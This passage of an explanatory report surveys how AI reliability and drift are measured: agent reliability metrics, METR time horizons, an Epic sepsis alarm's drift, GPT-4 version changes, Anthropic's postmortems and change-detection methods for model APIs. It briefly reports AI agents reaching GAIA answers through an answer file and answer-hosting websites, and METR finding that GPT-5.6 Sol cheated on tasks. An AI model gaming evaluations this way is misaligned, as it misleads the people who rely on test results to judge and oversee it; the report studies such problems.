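Calibration and safety have improved most. Agents' confidence now roughly matches how often they succeed, and the newest models break far fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds are still the most common violation. Discrimination, meaning how well an agent's confidence separates the tasks it completed from those it failed, has improved less. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models' confidence did not usefully separate the two on τ-bench, and that some of the newest models were worse at this than older ones on GAIA.

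The Brier score partly conceals this because it rises with accuracy. An agent that completes 80 percent of its tasks and reports 80 percent confidence on every one scores 0.84, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish the tasks it completes from those it fails. The most accurate agent on the tracker also completes 80 percent but scores only 0.81, less than if it had reported 80 percent confidence every time.

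The researchers report little progress on consistency, and they found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. They suggest that large models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a problem. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but put them in different orders. The corrected outcome scores are more encouraging. The four most accurate agents on the tracker have the four highest scores for outcome consistency, between 0.81 and 0.87, and all but one of the others score 0.73 or less. The lack of progress is clearer in how agents carry out a task than in whether they get the same result.

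The overall score moves so slowly partly because robustness, which makes up a third of it, had little room to rise. Most agents were already close to the maximum for handling faults and changed formats. Rewording the task still caused problems, particularly on GAIA, where an agent that reads a question slightly differently may run a different search. On τ-bench, a misreading has a more limited effect because the agent has few actions available.

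### How the benchmarks' own faults affected the scores

Removing τ-bench's faulty tasks raised accuracy. It also improved predictability and safety for nearly all the agents, but did not reliably improve consistency or robustness. The result for consistency is unsurprising, because an agent wrongly marked as failing all five runs of a task counts as perfectly consistent. The clean set also has only 26 tasks. For an agent that completes about 80 percent of them, the standard error can be as large as 8 percentage points, and running them more times would not remove the uncertainty that comes from having so few tasks.

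While preparing the final paper, the researchers found that agents working on GAIA could open a file containing the correct answer, and that many had gone straight to websites that host the answers. They blocked both routes. They also fixed a missing software component that had made agents fail every task involving an Excel file. An agent that looks up the answer will appear accurate and may appear consistent, so these checks matter as much as the choice of formula.

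### Two objections

Rabanser and colleagues accept that enough improvement in models would make agents reliable, since an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent, but they say current agents are far from that point. In their blog post, they estimate that autonomous agents in high-stakes work would need 99.9 to 99.999 percent accuracy before the pattern of failures stopped mattering, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course for that. At 99 percent accuracy, an agent that handles 10,000 requests a day fails on 100 of them. If nobody can predict which 100, someone has to check all 10,000 or accept the losses.

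The authors concede that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They reject that projection because they expect the step from 99 to 99.9 percent to be as hard as the step from 90 to 99. That is plausible, but they cannot test it with their data.

The other objection is that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool should not offer the same ideas every time, and a programmer may not care in which order an agent edits files if the code works. The paper's answer is that users can drop or reweight any metric that does not suit them. This is fair, but it undermines the overall score as a way to rank agents. The least accurate agent on the tracker completes 16.7 percent of its tasks but scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, largely because it keeps failing. Another agent completes 66.5 percent and scores only 0.69, even though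 an airline would prefer it.

How much an agent's inconsistency matters depends on whether someone checks its work. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time can be useful to someone who reviews its output and still be unfit to issue refunds without review.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expresses an agent's ability as a length of time. On METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50 percent time horizon is the length of task at which an agent should succeed half the time. The length is how long a skilled person takes, so it measures difficulty and not how long the agent runs. METR's staff run each agent several times on a set of mostly software tasks, then fit a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

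p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50 percent horizon and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. The 80 percent horizon, for example, is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of November 20, conclude that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and also harder to measure. The 80 percent horizons in METR's data file cover earlier models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these figures from the file as it stood in October 2026, with 95 percent intervals in brackets:

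| Model | Released | 80% horizon, minutes | 50% horizon, hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 186 (96–402) | 17.4 (8.5–55.1) | 5.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 90 (52–159) | 6.4 (3.9–11.6) | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 70 (27–170) | 12.0 (5.3–60.6) | 10.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 66 (32–132) | 5.9 (3.3–13.6) | 5.4 |
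| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 54 (24–109) | 5.7 (3.1–12.8) | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 49 (21–105) | 4.9 (2.7–10.4) | 6.0 |

The 80 percent horizon is about four to ten times shorter than the 50 percent horizon. At ratios like these, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 20 hours would have an 80 percent horizon of 2 to 5 hours. Models can also rank differently at the two levels. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is nearly twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's at 50 percent but shorter at 80 percent, although the intervals overlap.

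These figures suggest faster progress than Rabanser and colleagues describe. On METR's curves, the predicted chance of completing a one-hour task was about 77 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 91 percent for the early Mythos Preview five months later. The intervals are wide, but the failure rate for tasks of a fixed length seems to have fallen by more than half. The curves don't show whether the remaining failures are predictable. METR reports that on tasks near GPT-5's 50 percent horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and varied on the rest. A 50 percent average therefore mixes tasks that an operator could safely hand over with tasks that the agent will never complete.

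METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon, because estimating one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. Extending the fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a 99 percent horizon of about 20 seconds, but that figure depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. In a March analysis of its own methods, METR (2026) tried counting every attempt by that model at tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The 80 percent horizon nearly doubled, but the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve the model's record. Occasional failures on easy tasks had been flattening the whole curve, and removing them made it steeper.

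*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refits the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and finds a related problem. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A small change in success rates can also greatly change a horizon within that range.

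Another limit is that most of the tasks have answers a computer can check, though the November update added some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the designs useful.

Even on checkable tasks, someone has to decide what counts as success. In June 2026, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of its tasks. Metavert reports that the model's 50 percent horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

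## A hospital sepsis alarm: detecting that the patients have changed

A sepsis alarm that worked last year may fail this year, even if nobody has changed its software, because the hospital's patients may have changed. A hospital can't keep its patients the same the way researchers can reuse the same tasks each time they test an AI agent.

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's severe reaction to an infection. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't tell at first whether a patient has sepsis. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released a model that uses a hospital's records to score each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model. The first version had fixed weights, so the same readings gave the same score in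 every hospital and every year.

### The alerts of spring 2020

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) checked the nurses' reports against records from four health systems. The study aligned the hospitals by the week of their first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day, at a threshold score of 6.

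| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Alerts per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9 |
| First case | 9,830 | 921 | 9 |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15 |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21 |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23 |

Part of the rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left them with fewer and sicker patients. But even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the rate only from 9 to 14 per 100. The rest of the rise came from a 43 percent increase in the number of alerts.

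It is less clear whether those alerts were wrong. Wong and colleagues did not measure their accuracy, and they note that more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave went to intensive care or died. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call the alerts spurious and argue that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of these researchers chaired the committee that switched the model off. Their explanation is plausible, but they give no accuracy figures to support it.

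### Different patients, or a different meaning of fever

The two accounts describe different kinds of drift. One is input drift, here an increase in patients with fevers. The other is concept drift, a change in the right answers, here because fevers that used to indicate bacterial sepsis now mostly indicate a virus.

Suppose a crude alarm goes off for every fever in a hospital with 1,000 patients:

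| | Before | Input drift only | Input and concept drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with fever (alerts) | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Of these, with bacterial sepsis | 30 | 90 | 30 |
| Correct alerts | 30% | 30% | 10% |

Nurses would get 300 alerts in either of the last two cases. In one, the alarm is as accurate as before and the hospital needs more nurses, while in the other the hospital needs a new alarm. If the cause of the fevers had changed but their number had stayed at 100, the alert count would have stayed the same.

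Most causes of drift are more ordinary than a pandemic. Finlayson and colleagues list new codes for recording diagnoses, more sensitive blood tests and mergers that bring in rural patients. They also mention payment rules that led hospitals to record sepsis more often, which changed the diagnoses treated as correct even though the patients had not changed.

### Testing the inputs

A two-sample test compares recent patients with a reference group from a period when the model worked acceptably. The tester measures how far apart the two groups are, then pools all the patients and randomly splits them into two new groups thousands of times, measuring again after each split. If the random groups are very rarely as far apart as the real ones, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

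*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) applied a two-sample test to 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group. The test detected the first wave of COVID-19, with some delay. The diagnostic model's average discrimination, the chance that it scores a patient with a condition above one without it, hardly changed, so the inputs had drifted without obvious harm. In simulated shifts, though, performance on individual conditions changed more than the averages did, so a stable average may hide a problem for some patients.

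The test also needed a lot of data. When the researchers simulated a rise in the share of male patients, samples of 500 X-rays never produced a significant result, and samples of 4,000 did so only once the rise reached 40 percent. A small clinic could take months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

Banks use a simpler measure, the population stability index, for models that predict which borrowers will default. As du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, explain, a bank may wait 12 months to learn who defaulted, so in the meantime it checks whether its customers still resemble the ones it built the model on. It sorts them into bands and calculates:

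PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p/q)

Here q is a band's share of the reference group and p is its share now. For a hospital whose patients have become older, the calculation might look like this:

| Age band | q | p | p − q | ln(p/q) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.405 | 0.0405 |
| 40 to 64 | 0.40 | 0.35 | −0.05 | −0.134 | 0.0067 |
| 65 and over | 0.30 | 0.45 | +0.15 | +0.405 | 0.0608 |
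| Total | | | | | 0.108 |

By convention, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small one, and more than 0.25 a substantial one. This hospital's 0.108 is therefore a small change. The index measures only the size of a change, not whether it is harmful. Swapping the two columns of shares gives the same result, although the patients would then have become younger and probably less prone to sepsis.

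Du Pisanie and colleagues object that the conventional limits also ignore sample size. With ten equal bands and only 100 patients, the index averages about 0.09 when nothing has changed, and exceeds 0.1 roughly a third of the time. Significance tests have the opposite fault, because in a large enough sample they detect trivial changes. In one example, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50 to 50.5 percent. A standard test strongly rejects the idea that nothing has changed (p = 0.0015), but the index is only 0.0001.

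Neither method can detect pure concept drift, because it leaves the inputs unchanged.

### A model that was weak before the pandemic

An outcome test checks the alerts against which patients turned out to have sepsis. In 2021 researchers at Michigan published one that covered 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model set off alerts in 6,971 stays. Only 843 of those (12 percent) involved sepsis, and the model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67 percent). It identified 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated in time. Its discrimination was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

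The hospital stays ran from December 2018 to October 2019, before the pandemic, so the pandemic can't explain why the model was less accurate than claimed. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the gap to how Epic developed the model. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could score well by detecting treatment that a doctor had already begun. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition of sepsis was not the clinically useful one.

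To show drift, a tester has to compare a model's performance in two periods, in the same place and with the same definition of the outcome. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* makes this comparison for another sepsis model, trained on intensive-care records from 2008 to 2010. For every 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, the model missed one more of the 11 sepsis cases and raised seven more false alarms than it had in its original period. Neither study of Epic's model can show how much the pandemic reduced its accuracy, because the 24-hospital study has no outcomes and the Michigan validation covers only one period.

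### The second version

Epic released a second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, this version is trained on each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its discrimination ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version in the same systems. The first version's wide range came from differences between hospitals, which someone comparing results carelessly could mistake for drift.

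False alarms remain common. At a threshold that caught 60 percent of the sepsis cases in the analysis, between 13 and 26 percent of the patients with alerts had sepsis. Catching that 60 percent required a threshold score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could catch a very different share of its sepsis cases.

The 60 percent figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis before a blood count was available, because the model can't give reliable scores in the first hour without one. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as misses, the alarm caught about 42 percent of all cases there.

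An Epic spokesperson told the journalist Anuja Vaidya that studies critical of the company's tools had mostly looked at first-generation models. This is only a partial defence, because more than 100 health organisations were still using the first sepsis model in August 2025, compared with 95 that had moved to the second.

### When treatment changes the outcome

Outcome tests also understate a model's accuracy once doctors act on its alerts, because treatment prevents some of the cases it correctly predicted. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of them would go into septic shock without extra treatment, as would 10 of the patients it does not flag. Its alerts are right 40 percent of the time, and it catches 80 percent of the cases. Now suppose that doctors treat everyone it flags and prevent half of the 40 cases. The records will contain only 20 cases among the flagged patients,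 so the alerts will seem to be right 20 percent of the time and to catch 67 percent of the cases. Both figures would fall further if the treatment were more effective.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction:

true share of correct alerts = observed share − (effect of the model on the overall outcome rate ÷ share of patients flagged)

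In this example, the model flagged 10 percent of patients and lowered the overall rate of shock from 5 percent to 3 percent, an effect of −0.02. The corrected share of correct alerts is 0.20 − (−0.02/0.10), or 0.40, which matches the true share. In the researchers' simulations, when alerts raised the probability of treatment by 0.16, the uncorrected share was about 65 percent below the true share.

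The method requires a hospital to know how well the treatment works for the patients who receive it. This is hard to estimate because the hospital can't be sure it has accounted for every difference between them and other patients. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, while Epic's model makes one every 15 minutes. A hospital could instead hide the alerts for a random group of patients, which would give a fair comparison but might deny them timely care. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) discusses using only patients who received no extra treatment. This is safer, but doctors probably gave those patients no extra treatment because they looked less ill.

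Treatment makes an alarm look worse if the outcome is shock or death, but it may make the alarm look better if the outcome is a diagnosis that depends on what doctors order. In the 2026 validation, a patient counted as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders and so help the patient meet the definition, which would make the alert count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's measured accuracy, though sepsis rates after its introduction stayed in line with earlier ones.

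### False alarms from repeated tests

If a hospital runs an independent test on its model every week, and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or about 93 percent. If it tests 20 inputs separately each week, with the same 5 percent chance for each, it should expect about one false alarm a week.

Fixed limits on accuracy have the same weakness. *SMART*, a template for documenting clinical AI, includes an example plan in which staff review a model every quarter and revalidate it if its discrimination falls below 0.72. If a model's true discrimination is 0.75 and a hospital sees 50 cases among 1,000 patients each quarter, the measured figure would, by the usual approximation, fall below 0.72 in about 23 percent of quarters by chance alone. Quarterly reviews would also have been too slow in 2020, when the alert rate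 more than doubled in three weeks.

A stricter threshold for each test reduces false alarms but makes real drift harder to detect. Sequential tests handle this trade-off better. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes one such test. The tester chooses a measure of harm, such as the error rate, and calculates a lower bound on it that remains valid however often the tester checks it. The alarm sounds only when this bound rises above the original error rate plus a tolerance, so small or harmless changes in the inputs do not set it off.

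The method needs outcomes. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) instead estimates which predictions are likely to be wrong. This is faster, but estimates learned from earlier patients could miss a change in what a fever means. Both this paper and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) track the average error since release, so a long period of low error can hide a recent rise. If a model's error rate is 10 percent for 50 weeks and then jumps to 20 percent, the average takes another 13 weeks to pass 12 percent.

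### What the US regulator has asked for

Epic's first sepsis model did not need review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Pew's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* notes that no formal system monitored the model's performance across hospitals. FDA review would not have guaranteed monitoring. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9 percent of FDA-approved healthcare AI models had plans to monitor them after release.

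So far the FDA has mostly asked questions. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the agency asked which measures hospitals and companies use to detect drift, what triggers a closer look and how they respond when performance falls, and stated that the request set no policy. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, again asking about monitoring. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is also among the agency's priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year.

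The most concrete step is an FDA contract with ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, to develop a surveillance system for AI devices. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports more than 1,600 authorised devices. A system limited to authorised devices would miss any alarm that, like Epic's first model, reached hospitals without FDA review.

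## Chatbots that change after release: GPT-4, Claude and a calibrated test

Companies keep changing their chatbots, often without telling users, whereas Epic's first sepsis model stayed the same while the patients changed. Comparing the old and new versions of a chatbot can reveal this drift, but even an unchanged chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so the tester has to separate a change in the system from ordinary variation.

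### The prime-number test

By the summer of 2023, many users believed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had got worse since its March release. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) seemed to confirm this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and of the older GPT-3.5. In one test, they asked each version whether 500 numbers were prime and told it to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 percent to 2.4 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4 percent to 86.8 percent. Scientific American's article *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* opened with the GPT-4 figures.

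All 500 numbers were prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who later worked with Rabanser on the agent metrics, pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. On such a test, a model can get full marks or none without doing any arithmetic:

| Model's answer to every question | Score on 500 primes | Score on 500 composites | Score on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Prime" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
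| "Not prime" | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore tried 500 composite numbers (numbers that are not prime). They left out any with a factor below 30, so that a model could not get the answer from the last digit. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. In most cases, none of the versions actually checked whether the number had factors. The March GPT-4 would list the primes it needed to divide by and then give an answer without dividing.

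The fall from 97.6 to 2.4 percent was therefore mostly a change in GPT-4's default answer. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a change in behaviour (what a model does with a particular prompt) rather than capability (what it can do with the right prompt). Capabilities come mainly from a model's long, expensive initial training. Behaviour also depends on fine-tuning, a cheaper round of further training that companies repeat regularly. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the distinction is little comfort to users whose prompts have stopped working.

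They made a similar objection to the programming test. In March, 52 percent of GPT-4's solutions to 50 problems ran and passed when the researchers submitted them unedited, and in June only 10 percent did. But the June version had begun putting formatting marks around its code, which look tidy in a chat window but stop a program from running. In a revised paper, Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code and tested the solutions again. GPT-4's score rose from 52 percent in March to 70 percent in June. A gain of nine problems out of 50 is weak evidence that GPT-4 had improved, but it shows that the original result was not evidence that its code had become worse.

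The revision also added a task that models could not pass by always answering "yes" or "no". They had to count "happy" numbers. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1 (7 becomes 49, then 97, 130, 10 and 1).

| GPT-4's accuracy at counting happy numbers | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Without an instruction to reason | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| With an instruction to reason step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% |

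When the prompt did not ask for reasoning, the June version did slightly better than the March one, but it had lost nearly all the benefit of being told to reason. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction, but the loss was serious for anyone who relied on that instruction, and a test that left the instruction out would have missed it.

Some changes in a chatbot's output affect only the software that reads it. When Chen and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer yes or no inside square brackets, its compliance fell from 99.5 percent to 0.5 percent. The June version still used the brackets but capitalized "Yes". A person would hardly notice, but a program that looks for the exact lower-case word could reject almost every answer.

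Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. On questions from an American medical licensing exam, GPT-4's score fell only from 86.6 percent in March to 82.4 percent in June, but 12.2 percent of its answers changed. The June version corrected some old mistakes but made a larger number of new ones, so a clinic that had checked the model's answers in March would have had to check them again.

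OpenAI offered these two dated versions side by side. The comparison shows how much an update can change, but it is not evidence that OpenAI changed a model without changing its name.

### Three server faults at Anthropic, 2025

A chatbot's answers can also get worse when the model has not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how problems in the servers and software that run its Claude models caused this in August and September 2025.

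On August 5, a routing error began sending about 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for a forthcoming version that could handle much longer texts. On August 29, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic across its servers, which unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests.

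The fault affected a larger share of users than of requests. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The system also tended to send follow-up messages to the same server as the first, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4, but the fix took longer to reach all platforms.

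The second fault began on August 25 with a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to probabilities it calculates. The wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should have been very unlikely, so an English answer could include Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious errors. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

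The third fault appeared when engineers removed an old workaround. In December 2024, they had found that the most probable token sometimes vanished from the list of candidates, because parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and ranked different tokens highest, so they added a workaround. In late August 2025, they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

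Anthropic confirmed this fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change on September 4. It reversed the change in Opus 3 on September 12, after users reported similar problems. It could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too. It also replaced the approximate method with an exact one.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late that month. It gives several reasons for the delay. Its tests were noisy and missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

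A fault that affects few requests also has little effect on the average success rate. Suppose being sent to the wrong server made a request 20 percentage points less likely to get a good answer. With 0.8 percent of requests affected, the overall success rate would have fallen by only 0.16 points. Even in the worst hour, it would have fallen by only 3.2 points.

Anthropic responded by developing tests that better distinguish a working system from a broken one. It also said it would run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use, where the tests could catch a routing error. It now checks for unexpected characters before each release, and it promised better tools for investigating users' reports.

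### Three product changes, 2026

The following spring, users again complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Intended benefit | Result | Fixed or reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Shorter waits | Users found Claude Code less intelligent | April 7 |
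| March 26 | Deleted old reasoning when a user resumed a session after more than an hour | Faster restarts | A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, making Claude forgetful and repetitive | April 10 |
| April 16 | Told the model to write less | Shorter answers | Worse code | April 20 |

The first problem had appeared in Anthropic's internal tests. Medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence but much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic thought the trade-off worthwhile, but many users disagreed. Users could have switched back to high effort, yet most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more prominent.

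The second problem got past human reviewers, automated reviews and several kinds of software test. It arose only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder for staff to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It later used two of its models to review the faulty code. When given all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

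The third change added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. The line limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final answers, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing found no harm. During the investigation, staff removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and ran a wider set of tests. One showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

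Anthropic does not say how many tests it ran or how much their results normally vary, so the drop could have been a false alarm from running many tests. Chance is a less likely explanation, though, because both models showed the drop. Reversing the change also had little downside, so it made sense not to wait for stronger evidence.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continues to test the effect of individual lines. It also said that more of its staff would use the same version of Claude Code as the public. It will run longer trials of changes that might make Claude less intelligent, and release those changes gradually.

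None of the three changes affected Anthropic's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude. A researcher testing Claude through the API that spring would have found nothing wrong while people using Claude Code were getting worse results.

### Detecting changes from outside

Outsiders could check whether a model has changed by repeating a benchmark every few hours, but this is expensive. One project that tested five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a much cheaper method. It sends a model the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, along with the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave its top candidates for that token.

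These numbers vary a little even when nobody has changed the model, partly because a server processes each request together with others. The researchers therefore repeat the request and average the results for each token. They measure the difference between two periods as:

S = (1/n) × Σ |a_i − b_i|

Here a_i and b_i are the average log probabilities of token i in the first and second periods, and n is the number of tokens. If three tokens average −0.5, −1.5 and −2.5 in one period and −0.8, −1.2 and −2.5 in the next, S is (0.3 + 0.3 + 0)/3, or 0.2. The researchers shuffle the responses between the two periods, as in the two-sample test for hospital patients, to find out whether chance could explain a difference that large.

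The method works because almost any change to a model slightly alters all its probabilities, including those for a meaningless prompt. In experiments on small models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for a 100-question algebra test.

Chauvin and colleagues then tracked 189 endpoints (each a model served by a particular provider) every hour for more than four months. To limit false alarms, they flagged a change only if S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and passed a fixed minimum. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. All but three involved models with published weights, which users might expect to stay the same. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply.

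OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes over a combined 6.9 years of observation. By the 3/n rule, that is still consistent with up to 0.43 detectable changes per endpoint per year, if changes occur independently. The average for all providers was 0.86.

Only 23 percent of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes without them. They look for prompts where two tokens are almost equally likely to begin the response. At temperature zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but when two tokens are nearly tied, tiny variations in the calculation can produce either one. A small change to the model is usually enough to break the tie, so that only one of the two tokens appears.

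To find such prompts, the researchers send each candidate three times and keep those that produce more than one answer. A prompt with two exactly tied tokens would pass this filter 75 percent of the time. They monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, confirmed one of them. The company had redirected requests for a model from the French company Mistral to a different model with twice as many parameters.

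Both methods show that something changed, but not whether the model became better or worse. One alarm in the first study probably came from a superficial change in how a provider converted tokens into text, since the probabilities had stayed the same. The methods also use only the start of an answer to a very short prompt, so they would not detect a bug like Claude Code's, which affected only long sessions that users had resumed. They are most useful for deciding when to run a fuller test.

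Providers could make much of this testing unnecessary by disclosing their changes. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine AI developers tell the public. All nine give their models dated or numbered names, and seven publish safety figures, but none lets outsiders verify that the model answering their requests is the one the developer evaluated. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. Six of the nine also have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way.

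Although a co-author checked the evidence, one person scored all the developers, so small differences in their totals mean little. The lack of any means of verification is a firmer finding, because the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples. The technology for verification exists and is used by Replicate, a company that hosts models. Replicate labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so a tester can later confirm that the version hasn't changed.

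Businesses that depend on a chatbot can also test it themselves. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose in *Test Before You Deploy* that these businesses write down what the model must do, group their tests by type of risk and block any update that fails. In a small trial with 25 prompts, a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suggest that Anthropic had silently changed something. But in the same trial, identical prompts sometimes passed on one run and failed on another, so the failure could also have been chance. To tell whether the model had changed, the researchers would have needed to know how much an unchanged model's results vary.

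### A test that measures its own noise

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) starts with that variation. Its test concerns a model's disposition, meaning stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. Fine-tuning a model for an unrelated purpose can accidentally change these tendencies.

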